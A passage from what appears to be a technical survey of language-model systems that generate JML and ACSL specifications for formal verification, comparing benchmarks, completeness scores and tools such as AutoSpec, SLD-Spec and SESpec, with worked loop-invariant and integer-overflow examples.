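A mutant of `largest` might replace `a[i] > max` with `a[i] < max` and so return the smallest element. The verifier rejects this mutant under the full contract, but would accept it under a contract that requires only that the result be an element of the array.

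Some mutants behave like the original program. For example, changing `a[i] > max` to `a[i] >= max` never changes the result, so a correct contract cannot reject the mutant. Le-Cong and colleagues filter out such mutants automatically, and when they inspected 232 of the remaining ones by hand, only three were equivalent to the original. They also compared the score with human judgement on 20 specifications. The eight judged complete scored 0.91 on average and the twelve judged incomplete scored 0.77, so a score of about 0.8 does not indicate that a specification is nearly complete.

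Misu and colleagues object that the score counts every failed verification as a detected fault. In the 55 specifications they examined, only 27% of detections came from a postcondition that ruled out the mutant's result. Timeouts accounted for 32%, and other verification failures for 40%. For instance, starting the loop of `largest` at `i = 0` only adds a comparison of the first element with itself, but it breaks the invariant `1 <= i` and so counts as a detected fault. On the same 55 specifications, however, the score agreed better with human ratings of completeness than Misu and colleagues' own measure did. The score ranks specifications well but does not show which line to repair.

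The completeness score also covers only specifications that verify. The open model CodeLlama-34B reached 100% completeness on FormalBench with a success rate of 0.1%, or one program out of 700.

### Results on FormalBench

FormalBench began with 966 machine-written Java solutions to short programming exercises. Le-Cong and colleagues kept the 824 that passed their tests, then narrowed these to 700 by strengthening the tests and inspecting each program by hand. They created 6,219 variants of these programs using 18 kinds of changes that preserve behavior, such as renaming variables or turning a `switch` into `if` statements.

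A specification is considered consistent here if it is well formed and true of the program. OpenJML may prove this, refute it or reach no conclusion. Without examples in the prompt, the strongest models produced verified specifications for about 10% of the programs. The best result without repair was 16.6%, from DeepSeek-V3 with a prompt that divided the task into steps and demonstrated them. On programs with loops, success rates stayed below 10%. Reasoning models such as o3-mini succeeded no more often, but their verified specifications were usually more complete.

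Syntax errors were the most frequent failure. Without examples, about a quarter of the responses were not JML, and some were ordinary Java comments. The next most common failure came from `\sum` and `\product`, which OpenJML cannot reason about even though they are legal JML. A human expert would define a helper function and prove lemmas about it. Unproved postconditions, faulty loop invariants and possible arithmetic overflow together made up almost 30% of the failures.

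Le-Cong and colleagues then gave the three best models advice tailored to each error. After several rounds, success rates rose from about 16% to 20%, and failure rates fell from over 50% to under 30%, so most of the repaired specifications ended up inconclusive rather than proved. Finally, they tried SpecGen's mutations, which added only half a percentage point.

Le-Cong and colleagues used the rewritten programs to test whether models depend on the surface form of the code. After producing a verified specification for the original program, DeepSeek-V3 failed on a rewritten version in 27.2% of cases, GPT-4o in 29.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 39.2%. They conclude that the models rely on syntactic patterns.

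Chance may explain part of this, because the models sampled their answers at random and could also have failed on a second attempt at the unchanged program. If the rewriting had only turned successes into failures, Claude's success rate would have dropped from 10.0% to about 6%. It dropped to 8.3%, so Claude must also have succeeded on some rewritten programs after failing on the originals.

### A second model after failure

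*AutoReSpec* (Ayon and Ahmed, 2026) passes a program to a second model when the first one fails. It sorts programs into the same five types as SpecGenBench and chooses the pair of models by type. For nested loops, it uses the small open model Llama 3 (8B) first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet second. The second model receives only the last failed version and OpenJML's errors, not the whole earlier conversation.

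The evaluation of AutoReSpec and SpecGen used 72 programs chosen for difficulty: 26 from SpecGenBench, 29 from SV-COMP and 17 from problem reports about OpenJML. In results from April 2026, AutoReSpec generated specifications that passed verification for 67 programs, and SpecGen did so for 58. AutoReSpec succeeded on 15 of the 17 programs with nested loops and SpecGen on 13. For loops with branches, AutoReSpec succeeded on 25 of 26 and SpecGen on 19. The average cost was $0.13 per Java class.

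With AutoReSpec, 67 of 72 programs (93%) passed, the success probability was 58.2%, and completeness was 69.2%. Success probability is the share of attempts that verify, and completeness is the share of mutants that the verified specifications reject. A program for which two of ten attempts verify counts as a full pass, but its success probability is 20%. Ayon and Ahmed average both percentages over the passing programs only. If the five failed programs are included as zeros, about 54% of all attempts succeeded.

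The advantage over SpecGen is uncertain. The difference in passes was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the differences in success probability and completeness were not significant.

Ayon and Ahmed also tested models separately on SpecGenBench, and the models with the most passes did not write the most complete specifications. Llama 3 (8B), with error messages from OpenJML, passed 103 of the 120 programs, but its completeness was 30%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with four examples and no error messages, passed 76 with a completeness of 90%. AutoReSpec passed 119 with a completeness of 60%, but it had up to twenty rounds per attempt, whereas the other configurations had at most ten.

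### Agents that receive completeness scores

Newer systems give the model feedback on how complete its specification is while it is still working. *From Helpful to Trustworthy* (2026) reports on AutoJML, an agent that runs the verifier, gets mutant-based feedback and searches the web. It passed 109 of 120 programs, with an average completeness of 79.3%, and 85.71% of the programs with nested loops.

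Misu and colleagues scored preconditions and postconditions separately and gave coding agents the scores as feedback. With this feedback, Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol produced verified contracts that passed at least three-quarters of each kind of postcondition check for 75% of SpecGenBench programs, up from 60%. For Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, that share rose from 52% to 62%, but the share of programs that verified at all fell from 86% to 74%. Judged by verification rate alone, the feedback would seem to have made Claude Code worse. However, a stronger postcondition is harder to prove, and the agents had only ten tool calls per program.

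### Auxiliary annotations for a given contract

Teuber and Beckert (2025), in *Next Steps in LLM-Supported Java Verification*, give the model a narrower task. A person writes the contract of the main method, and the model supplies a missing loop invariant or the contract of a method that the main method calls. The verifier KeY then checks everything together. The two short methods below have the same structure as their example:

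```java
//@ ensures \result == -2 * k;
int negatedDouble(int k) { return twice(-k); }

int twice(int k) { return k + k; }
```

KeY cannot prove the contract of `negatedDouble` until `twice` has a contract too. If the model proposes `ensures \result == 2 * k` for `twice`, KeY can prove both methods. A false postcondition makes the proof of `twice` fail, and one that is too weak makes the proof of `negatedDouble` fail. An impossible precondition for `twice` also makes the proof of `negatedDouble` fail, because `negatedDouble` has to satisfy it when calling `twice`. The model's mistakes can therefore prevent a proof, but they cannot make a false result look proved as long as the person's contract stays unchanged.

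Teuber and Beckert tested GPT-4o on 27 missing invariants and 14 missing contracts for called methods. They compared continuing the conversation with KeY's error messages against starting again without them. With the same number of attempts, fresh starts did about as well and sometimes better, partly because GPT-4o tended to make small changes to a wrong answer when a different answer was needed.

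Fresh starts are also cheaper, because providers charge by the token and in a conversation the model rereads all earlier exchanges at each step. Let *I*, *O* and *R* be the lengths, in tokens, of the initial prompt, each answer and each error message. Then *n* fresh attempts use *n*(*I* + *O*) tokens, and a conversation with *n* attempts uses *n*(*n* − 1)/2 × (*O* + *R*) more. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and answers and error messages of 200 each, ten fresh attempts use 12,000 tokens and a ten-step conversation uses 30,000.

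The best strategy combined fresh attempts with verifier feedback. Five separate conversations of ten steps each solved 24 of the 27 invariant tasks and 8 of the 14 contract tasks, compared with 23 and 7 for 50 fresh attempts. One of the two additional successes, an invariant for reversing an array, took eight steps of feedback. The other was luck, since it came in the first step of a conversation, before any feedback.

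*Path2Spec* provides more recent evidence, which suggests that the value of error messages depends on the model. Its system has the model list the possible paths through a program, write a contract for each path and merge the contracts. GPT-5 passed 255 of the 385 programs without repair and 325 with it. Repair did not help DeepSeek-R1, which passed 285 programs without it and 270 with it, or Qwen-Plus, which passed 255 and 248. These small losses may be due to chance, since results vary by a few points between runs.

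### When the code contains a bug

If a programmer mistakenly wrote `return twice(k)` in `negatedDouble`, no true contract for `twice` would let KeY prove the person's contract for `negatedDouble`, so the bug would be noticed. But a model that inferred the contract of `negatedDouble` from the code could write `ensures \result == 2 * k`, which KeY would prove despite the bug.

SpecGen works from the code, and Ma and colleagues say they aim to describe a program's actual behavior, which may differ from what the programmer intended.

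The usual test sets consist largely of working programs, so high scores on them do not measure how often a model would write a contract that specifies buggy behavior. Ma and colleagues modified the SV-COMP programs that were bound to violate an assertion, and Le-Cong and colleagues removed incorrect programs from FormalBench.

Completeness scores do not reveal the problem either, since they are calculated on the assumption that the given program is correct. If `largest` mistakenly contained `a[i] < max`, a contract specifying that it returns the smallest element could receive an excellent score. One of the mutants it rejected might even be the correct program, with `>` restored. The scores of Misu and colleagues have the same limitation, because the expected outputs come from running the reference program.

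Another approach is to derive the contract from a written requirement. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), the model receives the requirement and a hint about the method's signature, then writes the JML contract. A separate step checks the contract against the requirement before the model writes the Java code. Coding mistakes therefore can't affect the contract, but if the model misreads the requirement, the contract and the code may contain the same error.

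## Generating Frama-C annotations for nested loops

In a nested loop, the inner and outer loops each need their own invariant, and the inner invariant has to help prove that the outer one is preserved. SpecGen did worst on Java programs with nested loops, and the same difficulty arises for C programs in Frama-C. Programmers can sometimes use recursion instead when writing new code, but anyone annotating existing C code has to handle the loops as written.

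### The two invariants of a sorting function

The function below uses a simple form of selection sort. For each position `i`, the inner loop compares `a[i]` with every later element and swaps the two if the later one is smaller. ACSL allows a label before a clause, and the labels here are only names for the discussion.

```c
/*@ requires n >= 0;
    requires \valid(a + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns a[0 .. n-1];
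    ensures \forall integer p, q; 0 <= p <= q < n ==> a[p] <= a[q];
*/
void sort(int *a, int n) {
  /*@ loop invariant 0 <= i <= n;
      loop invariant front_sorted:
        \forall integer p, q; 0 <= p <= q < i ==> a[p] <= a[q];
      loop invariant front_small:
        \forall integer p, q; 0 <= p < i <= q < n ==> a[p] <= a[q];
      loop assigns i, a[0 .. n-1];
      loop variant n - i;
  */
  for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
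    /*@ loop invariant i < j <= n;
        loop invariant smallest:
          \forall integer k; i <= k < j ==> a[i] <= a[k];
        loop invariant front_small:
          \forall integer p, q; 0 <= p < i <= q < n ==> a[p] <= a[q];
        loop assigns j, a[i .. n-1];
        loop variant n - j;
    */
    for (int j = i + 1; j < n; j++) {
      if (a[j] < a[i]) { int t = a[i]; a[i] = a[j]; a[j] = t; }
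    }
  }
}
```

On the array 3, 1, 2, the function makes three comparisons.

| Moment | `i` | `j` | Array |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner loop starts for the first time | 0 | 1 | 3, 1, 2 |
| After comparing 3 with 1 | 0 | 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| After comparing 1 with 2 | 0 | 3 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Inner loop starts for the second time | 1 | 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| After comparing 3 with 2 | 1 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

The clause `front_sorted` states that the elements before index `i` are in ascending order, and `front_small` states that none of them exceeds any element from `i` onward. When the outer loop ends, `i` equals `n`, and `front_sorted` becomes the postcondition. Inside the inner loop, `smallest` states that `a[i]` is no larger than any element compared with it so far. Like the contract in el Hakim's sorting example, this contract does not require the output to contain the same elements as the input.

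The inner loop repeats `front_small` word for word because, after a loop, the only facts WP keeps about anything on the `loop assigns` list are those in the loop invariant. The inner loop's list contains `j` and the elements from `a[i]` onward. It doesn't include the front of the array, so WP keeps `front_sorted` without a restatement. But `front_small` compares the front with elements that are on the list, so the inner invariant must restate it.

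Suppose a model leaves out the inner copy of `front_small`. During the second pass of the outer loop, `i` is 1 and the array is 1, 3, 2. After the inner loop, the annotations guarantee only that the first element is still 1 and that the second is no larger than the third. The array 1, 0, 5 meets both conditions. The real loop only swaps elements, so it could never produce this array, but WP has to allow for it because no annotation rules it out. When `i` becomes 2, `front_sorted` requires `1 <= 0`. WP therefore cannot prove that the outer loop preserves `front_sorted` or, for the same reason, the outer `front_small`.

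The error messages point to two correct annotations in the outer loop, but the missing annotation belongs in the inner loop. Deleting the two that failed would leave the postcondition unprovable, because it depends on `front_sorted`.

How much of the outer invariant an inner invariant must repeat depends on the code. In the textbook version of selection sort, the inner loop only records the position of the smallest element, and the swap happens afterwards. The inner loop changes no array element, so WP keeps all the outer invariant's facts about the array without the inner invariant repeating them.

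### Single loops in 2023

Early experiments with ChatGPT and Frama-C did not include nested loops. In *Can ChatGPT support software verification?*, Jansen, Richter and Wehrheim (2023) took 106 C programs from SV-COMP, each with exactly one loop and a correct assertion, and removed the human-written invariants. They then asked the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to generate invariants, with up to five attempts per program.

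Frama-C proved at least one of the proposed invariants for 75 programs, but many of the proved invariants did not help it prove the programs' assertions. The proposed invariants allowed Frama-C to prove the assertions of 22 programs that it could not prove unaided, compared with 28 for the human-written invariants.

For 30 programs, the model copied a nearby assertion into the loop, and Frama-C accepted 23 of the copies. Copying works when the assertion is already true while the loop runs, but it would not work for the sorting function, where the whole array is in order only at the end.

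### AutoSpec and the order of annotation

*Enchanting Program Specification Synthesis by Large Language Models using Static Analysis* (Wen, Cao et al., 2024) introduces AutoSpec, which handles whole C programs, including nested loops and function calls. The user supplies the code and an assertion to prove, and AutoSpec produces the contracts and invariants. The experiments used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

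1. Static analysis, which examines the code without running it, builds a graph of the functions and loops. An arrow leads from each function or loop to whatever it calls or contains.
2. AutoSpec starts at the innermost piece and works outward. For a bubble sort with a separate `swap` function, the order is `swap`, the inner loop, the outer loop, the sorting function and finally `main`. The model sees one piece at a time, along with the annotations of the pieces it depends on and a few examples.
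3. Frama-C checks the candidates, and AutoSpec deletes those that are malformed or that Frama-C cannot prove.
4. If the assertion is still unproved, AutoSpec keeps the surviving annotations and asks for more, for up to five rounds.

AutoSpec makes an exception for nested loops by checking the syntax of an inner invariant immediately but waiting to prove it until the outermost loop also has annotations. It waits because inner invariants usually mention variables of the outer loop, and Frama-C has to process all the invariants together.

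Working from the inside out is a drawback in the sorting function, because the inner loop has to repeat `front_small` but the model writes the inner invariant before the outer one exists. The model must either predict what the outer loop will need or add the missing clause in a later round. The bubble sort in AutoSpec's tests has the same structure, since it also swaps elements in its inner loop. AutoSpec verified it in three of five runs, and each successful run took two or three rounds.

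Across four collections, AutoSpec verified 199 of 251 programs (79%). One collection, OOPSLA-13, consists of short numerical programs labelled by loop structure. AutoSpec verified 26 of its 30 programs with a single loop and 9 of its 12 with nested loops, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It did worse with deeper nesting, verifying one of three SV-COMP programs that Wen and colleagues describe as having loops nested three deep. For the other two, it found several correct annotations, but one or two necessary ones were still missing after five rounds.

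To measure what each part contributed, Wen and colleagues used the Frama-C problems, a public collection of 51 small exercises.

| Method (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | Programs verified |
|---|---|
| Whole program in one prompt, no examples | 5 |
| Whole program in one prompt, three examples | 9 |
| Program split into pieces, three examples | 26 |
| Full AutoSpec, one round | 27 |
| Full AutoSpec, up to five rounds | 31 |

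Splitting the program brought by far the largest gain, but about half of it came from exercises without loops, where AutoSpec only separates functions from the code that calls them. The bubble sort is the only program in the collection with more than one loop, so the table contains little evidence about whether separating inner loops from outer ones helps. It was also one of the four programs that AutoSpec could verify only with the additional rounds.

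### True annotations that a filter deletes

Like SpecGen, any system that deletes whatever the verifier cannot prove may delete true annotations. This can happen even with a single loop, as in this example from Jansen and colleagues, where `n` is at least 1, `k` is at least `n` and `j` is 0 before the loop:

```c
while (j <= n - 1) { j++; k--; }
```

The invariant `k >= 0` is true, but Frama-C rejects it on its own because it allows a state in which `k` is 0 and `j` is still less than `n`. One more pass would then make `k` negative. The model had also proposed `k >= n - j`, which ensures that `k` is at least 1 whenever the loop continues and so cannot fall below 0. Frama-C accepted the two clauses together. A filter therefore keeps `k >= 0` if it tests all the clauses together, but deletes it if it tests them one at a time.

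Testing clauses together is not enough when one depends on a clause that has not been generated yet. *Enhancing LLM-based Specification Generation via Program Slicing and Logical Deletion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a failure in AutoSpec. A function copies its argument `c` into `x`, then counts `x` down to zero while counting `y` up, and returns `y`. The model correctly wrote the loop invariant `0 <= x`, which holds at the start of the loop only if `c >= 0`. AutoSpec works outward from the loop, so the function did not yet have that precondition. Frama-C could not prove the invariant, so AutoSpec deleted it.

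The precondition was added only after the invariant had been deleted. The remaining annotations established that `y` equals `c - x` and that `x` is at most 0 when the loop ends. To prove that the function returns `c`, Frama-C also needed to know that `x` is exactly 0, which the deleted invariant would have let it conclude. Waiting for the outermost loop, as AutoSpec does, does not prevent this problem, because the function's contract comes even later.

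The time limit can also cause correct annotations to be deleted. One of Chen and colleagues' test programs has a loop with four branches, and some of its correct annotations take several hundred seconds to prove. Their system discarded them because its limit was eight seconds. After they raised the limit to 300 seconds and removed the incorrect annotations by hand, the program verified.

Filters can also keep the wrong candidate. ACSL allows only one `loop variant` per loop, but AutoSpec had collected three for one loop. Frama-C reported the first as a syntax error, regardless of whether it was correct. AutoSpec deleted that line and then the next, leaving an incorrect variant.

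### SLD-Spec: smaller pieces and a model as judge

Chen and colleagues built SLD-Spec to reduce these losses. It extends AutoSpec's procedure with slicing before the model writes annotations and *logical deletion* afterwards.

A program slice consists of the statements that can affect a chosen variable. SLD-Spec computes a slice for each local variable declared outside the loops, then selects slices until they cover every statement. For example, suppose a function's first loop copies a number and its second loop multiplies two numbers by repeated addition. Given the whole function, models tend to write facts about the product into the copying loop's invariant. After slicing, the model receives each loop separately.

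Slicing can separate two inner loops that do unrelated work inside the same outer loop, but it cannot separate the two loops of the sorting function. Both contribute to the final order of the array, so a slice for the array would contain both.

SLD-Spec replaces AutoSpec's early Frama-C check with logical deletion. A language model discards annotations that mention variables absent from the slice, restates the others in ordinary language and judges whether the code satisfies each description. SLD-Spec asks several times and takes the majority answer. In the counting example, the model can keep `0 <= x` because it is a sensible claim about the code, even though Frama-C could not yet prove it. Frama-C checks the remaining annotations only once the whole function has its contract, and SLD-Spec then deletes those that fail. A wrong judgement by the model can therefore make a proof fail, but it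 cannot make a false annotation pass.

This helps when the model writes a necessary supporting annotation late. If the model never repeats `front_small` in the inner loop, Frama-C will still reject `front_sorted` at the end, and SLD-Spec will delete `front_sorted`.

Of the 51 Frama-C problems, SLD-Spec verified 37, SpecGen's method 36 and AutoSpec 27. Chen and colleagues say they used OpenAI's interface but do not name the model. They also built 11 harder programs by combining and rearranging the problems. A program counted as verified if at least one of five runs succeeded.

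| Program type | Programs | AutoSpec | SpecGen | SLD-Spec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several loops in a row | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| One loop with several branches | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Two loops and a branch | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Nested loops | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

SLD-Spec's advantage over SpecGen disappears for nested loops. SpecGen, which annotates the whole program at once and then repairs the annotations, succeeded in all ten runs on the two programs, while SLD-Spec succeeded in seven. Two 18-line programs are too few to rank the methods, but the results give no evidence that slicing helps with nested loops. A model given both loops at once has at least a chance of generating compatible invariants for them.

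In SLD-Spec, logical deletion mattered more than slicing. The system verified none of the 11 programs without either step, none with slicing alone, eight with logical deletion alone, and ten with both. On the two nested programs, logical deletion alone succeeded in one run out of ten, so slicing did help once the early filter was removed. Both programs contain inner loops with separate tasks, which is the structure that slicing suits best.

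### Symbolic execution around the loops

*Integrating Symbolic Execution with LLMs for Automated Generation of Program Specifications* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents SESpec, which uses *symbolic execution* to reduce how much the language model has to write. Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. For each path through the code, it records the conditions for taking that path and the resulting value of every variable. For code without loops, this yields an exact postcondition without the language model.

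Symbolic execution cannot run a loop an unknown number of times, so SESpec prompts the model for an invariant at each loop. It first identifies the variables the loop changes, then builds a template with a gap for the model to fill for each of them. The template already states that the other variables keep their values, and it separates the case in which the loop never runs. In an example from aerospace software, a loop adds up the first `len` elements of an array. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and AutoSpec all generated the invariant `0 <= i <= len`, which is false at the start if `len` is negative. SESpec's template restricts such claims to the case `0 < len`.

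For nested loops, SESpec gives the model a template and a description of the starting state only for the outer loop. It symbolically executes the outer loop's body once and stops when it reaches the inner loop. The variables' values at that point depend on how many outer iterations have already run. Only the outer loop's invariant could describe them, and SESpec has not generated it yet. The model therefore has to annotate inner loops from the code alone.

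The results reflect this gap. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and five attempts per program, SESpec verified 354 of 395 programs.

| Program type | Verified | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | 56 | 58 | 97% |
| Single loop, linear arithmetic | 197 | 204 | 97% |
| Loops over arrays, pointers or lists | 45 | 53 | 85% |
| Loops with nonlinear arithmetic | 41 | 53 | 77% |
| Nested or several loops | 15 | 24 | 63% |
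| External or recursive calls | 0 | 3 | 0% |

The 24 programs with nested or multiple loops come from collections on which AutoSpec had also been tested. In Wen and colleagues' 2024 results, AutoSpec verified 17 of the 25 programs with more than one loop in those collections, using the much weaker GPT-3.5. The two papers classify at least one program differently, but SESpec clearly did not improve much on AutoSpec for these programs, though it did far better on structures and linked lists. Yang and colleagues list nested loops as future work.

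SESpec also treats failed annotations differently. It prompts the model to strengthen an invariant that is true but too weak to prove the assertion, and to weaken or adjust one that the loop does not preserve. SESpec deletes failed invariants only after using up its attempts, so the model has several chances to add a missing companion clause.

In an ablation on 100 programs, symbolic execution raised the share of valid and sufficient annotations by about 30% on average compared with the model alone. Adding the repair step raised it another 20% for programs that needed full contracts and produced a perfect score on the 70 that needed only loop annotations. The perfect score suggests that the selection was easier than the main test. Yang and colleagues describe the 100 programs as randomly chosen, but a random sample should have included some of the nested loops that SESpec failed on in the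 main test.

They also tested how much the systems rely on the assertion. On 133 single-loop programs, removing it lowered SESpec's success rate with GPT-4o from 94% to 80% and AutoSpec's from 86% to 58%. A model can use the assertion to work out what the invariant must help prove, but someone annotating a library from scratch often has no assertion.

*Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) goes further in repairing invariants instead of deleting them. Its method has the language model write a separate partial invariant for each branch of a loop. When the solver finds a counterexample, the system identifies the branch it belongs to and has the model rewrite only that branch's partial invariant. The method solved 35 of 54 difficult loops with branches, six more than the best earlier system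 based on a language model. It handles branches inside a single loop. A similar method for nested loops would also have to account for the fact that a failure in the outer invariant could come from a gap in the inner one.

### AutoSpec+ with newer models

*Formally Specifying the Intended Behavior of the Program* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) presents AutoSpec+, a successor to AutoSpec by the same developers. Like AutoSpec, it annotates from the inside out and filters the results with Frama-C. Each new round keeps the annotations that Frama-C has accepted and concentrates on the parts that still fail. AutoSpec+ can also query several models and use any candidate that Frama-C accepts, and it handles programs spread over several files.

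AutoSpec+ also tries to add a `loop variant` to each loop to prove termination, and found one for 142 of the 152 verified programs that were meant to terminate. Kamath (2024) had already combined language models with Frama-C to prove that C programs terminate, in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*, although Wen and colleagues present this as something other systems lack.

| Collection | Programs | AutoSpec, GPT-3.5 (2024) | AutoSpec+, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2026) | AutoSpec+, five models (2026) |
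|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyGuS, single loops | 133 | 114 | 131 | 132 |
| OOPSLA-13, some nested loops | 46 | 38 | 41 | 41 |
| SV-COMP, some nested loops | 21 | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| Frama-C problems | 51 | 31 | 31 | 39 |
| Functions from a certificate parser | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 257 | 205 | 224 | 234 |

The total share of programs verified rose from 80% to 91%, mostly because of the single loops in SyGuS. AutoSpec+ has no separate result for nested loops. In the two collections that contain most of them, it left 8 of 67 programs unverified, compared with 13 for AutoSpec. The other four models verified no programs in these collections that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not. Each program cost between 0.2 and 3.6 cents, depending on the model.

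The ablation results differ from those in 2024. On the Frama-C problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro verified 43% of the programs from a plain prompt with five attempts, whereas GPT-3.5 had verified at most 9 of 51. Splitting the program into pieces now helped only a little, while repeated rounds with Frama-C helped a lot. Newer models apparently need less help to keep track of a short program, but they still need the verifier to find their mistakes.

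AutoSpec+ lowered the success rate of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. On Live-FM-Bench, a newer and harder collection of C programs, DeepSeek-R1 verified 38% of the programs in five attempts alone, but only 21% as part of AutoSpec+. Llama 3.3, a weaker model, improved from 7% to 22% with AutoSpec+. Splitting a program helps a model that cannot follow all of it, but may hinder a more capable one, particularly where an inner loop's invariant depends on what is needed to verify the outer loop.

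## Single-attempt Frama-C annotations and integer edge cases

AutoSpec and its successors let the model try again after Frama-C rejects an annotation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) compares the single-attempt annotations of three models with those of two rule-based tools. One of these tools is RTE, the Frama-C plug-in that adds checks for run-time errors. Such errors often occur only at extreme values, which programmers and models easily overlook.

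### The absolute value of the smallest integer

The contract of this function promises a non-negative result:

```c
/*@ assigns \nothing;
    ensures \result >= 0;
*/
int absolute(int x) {
  if (x >= 0) return x;
  return -x;
}
```

A 32-bit `int` ranges from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Negating the smallest value gives 2,147,483,648, which is one too large to fit. The C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined. On most machines the function would return −2,147,483,648 again, which violates the contract.

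WP on its own can miss this problem because it assumes by default that no run-time errors occur. RTE inserts an assertion in front of each operation that might fail, such as a memory access, a division or an addition. For `return -x`, the assertion amounts to this:

```c
/*@ assert signed_overflow: -x <= 2147483647; */
```

WP now has to prove the assertion for every negative `x`. It is true for all of them except −2,147,483,648, so the proof fails. Kosmatov, Prevosto and Signoles (2013), in *Proof of Programs with Frama-C*, ask beginners to explain this failure as an exercise. One more line in the contract makes the proof pass:

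```c
requires x > -2147483648;
```

The compiled function still overflows on the smallest integer because the compiler ignores annotations, but the precondition now makes callers responsible for avoiding that input. If another function calls `absolute(a - b)`, WP requires a proof that `a - b` is not the smallest integer, so the calling function must test for that value or pass the restriction on to its own callers. If nobody verifies the callers, the overflow can still happen. Kosmatov and colleagues stress that a contract guarantees nothing when its precondition is false.

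The restriction is reasonable here because the GNU C Library manual, quoted in the course slides *Frama-C y su plugin WP*, also leaves the standard function `abs` undefined for the smallest `int`. Another option is to change the code. Barrie posted a version on the Frama-C mailing list that returns the largest `int` when given the smallest. It needs no precondition, but that result is off by one. A model that annotates existing code cannot change the function, so a complete proof requires the precondition.

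### The programs in CASP

The test programs come from a dataset that Hertzberg, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues built from public code (*CASP*, 2025). Among 25.7 million C files, they found only 2,958 with ACSL annotations, and 1,180 of those needed only the standard C libraries. Frama-C, using both WP and RTE, verified 292 of the 1,180 unmodified.

Hertzberg and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash repair the other 888 files. The model received Frama-C's unproved goals for up to seven rounds, with instructions to change as little as possible and to state what the programmer had probably intended. It repaired 177 files, or 20%. They extracted 506 functions with their contracts from the resulting 469 verified files and inspected each pair by hand. They kept only functions that do not depend on other functions in the file, and most are short.

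Beg and colleagues used CASP's collection of source files rather than its extracted pairs. They count 506 files, although Hertzberg and colleagues list 469. After they stripped the files down to plain C, 151 were empty or incomplete, leaving 355. These should be easier than typical C code, because CASP includes only files that Frama-C had already verified with some set of annotations.

### One attempt with five methods

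A rule-based Python script, RTE and three models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and OLMo 3.1 32B) each annotated the 355 files. WP then tried to prove the resulting goals with four solvers, one at a time. Beg and colleagues calculated the share of goals proved in each file and averaged those shares across files. The averages below are for Alt-Ergo.

| Method | Files counted | Average share proved | Alt-Ergo timeouts | Z3 timeouts | CVC4 timeouts |
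|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based method A | 115 | 99.2% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 149 | 94.9% | 130 | 22 | 13 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 134 | 83.1% | 92 | 77 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 177 | 81.0% | 272 | 20 | 8 |
| Rule-based method B | 207 | 71.9% | 278 | 91 | 27 |

The table calls the rule-based methods A and B because the paper contradicts itself about which is which. Its summary identifies A as RTE and B as the script, but its detailed results give A's file counts to the script and B's to RTE. The detailed results also list 366 Alt-Ergo timeouts for B instead of 278. Their identification of B as RTE is more plausible because RTE adds assertions but no preconditions, so many of its assertions should be unprovable, like the one in `absolute` before the contract had a `requires` line.

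In the final version, for a workshop in June 2026, Beg and colleagues conclude that rule-based approaches verify more reliably than language models. Their numbers do not support this in general, because one rule-based method had the highest average and the other had the lowest, regardless of which labelling is correct.

The ranking also depends on which files the averages include. Each method's average covers between 115 and 207 of the 355 files. If the missing files counted as zero, method A would fall from 99% to 32%, while DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 would both score about 40% and method B 42%. Counting a missing file as zero is fair if Frama-C could not read its annotations, but too harsh if the file contained nothing to prove.

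The solvers differed far more in timeouts than in proofs. On GPT-5.2's annotations, Alt-Ergo timed out on 272 goals and CVC4 on 8, but they proved 81.0% and 81.6% of goals on average. On OLMo's annotations, all four solvers proved the same average share. CVC4 probably stopped early on goals that Alt-Ergo worked on until the time limit. A different solver would therefore have saved time but proved hardly any more goals.

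### Safety checks and functional contracts

Proof rates are hard to interpret unless the annotations being proved are comparable. For a function that divides by `size`, a guard against division by zero follows immediately from the precondition `size > 0`. A contract stating that the function returns the average of an array needs a definition of the sum and a loop invariant that relates the sum to the elements read so far, so there are many more ways for its proof to fail.

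For the earlier function `largest`, RTE would add assertions that each array access is valid and that `i + 1` fits into an `int`, but none about the maximum. If the function returned the smallest element instead, these assertions would be just as easy to prove.

Beg and colleagues say the rule-based methods focus on safety properties. The models wrote a wider range of annotations, including functional contracts, but some were redundant or weak. A model can therefore have a lower proof rate because it attempted more or because it made more mistakes, and the study does not distinguish these causes. It measured proof rates, timeouts and processing time, but not how much wrong behavior the annotations rule out. Its recommendation to combine rule-based checks with generated contracts is sensible, since RTE can check for overflow whatever the model writes.

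### What further attempts add

The repair of the CASP files shows that feedback can help even a fairly weak model. None of the 888 files verified at first, but 177 did after Gemini 2.0 Flash used Frama-C's messages to repair them.

*Beyond Basic Specifications?* (Chen et al., February 2026) compared deleting failed annotations with having the model revise them. The comparison used 49 small C programs with ordinary contracts and loop annotations. GPT-5 verified 32 programs with deletion and 39 with revision, while Gemini 2.5 Pro verified 42 with deletion and 47 with revision. Revision took more than twice as long on average.

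*AutoACSL* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026), a system that uses several rounds, has also done well on CASP. With GPT-5.2, it fully verified about 79% of the 413 CASP programs in its test set. In the single-attempt study, GPT-5.2 had countable results for only half of the files, so it probably fully verified fewer than half. However, the two studies used different selections of programs, and AutoACSL gives the model more than error messages.

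### Facts about arithmetic in the prompt

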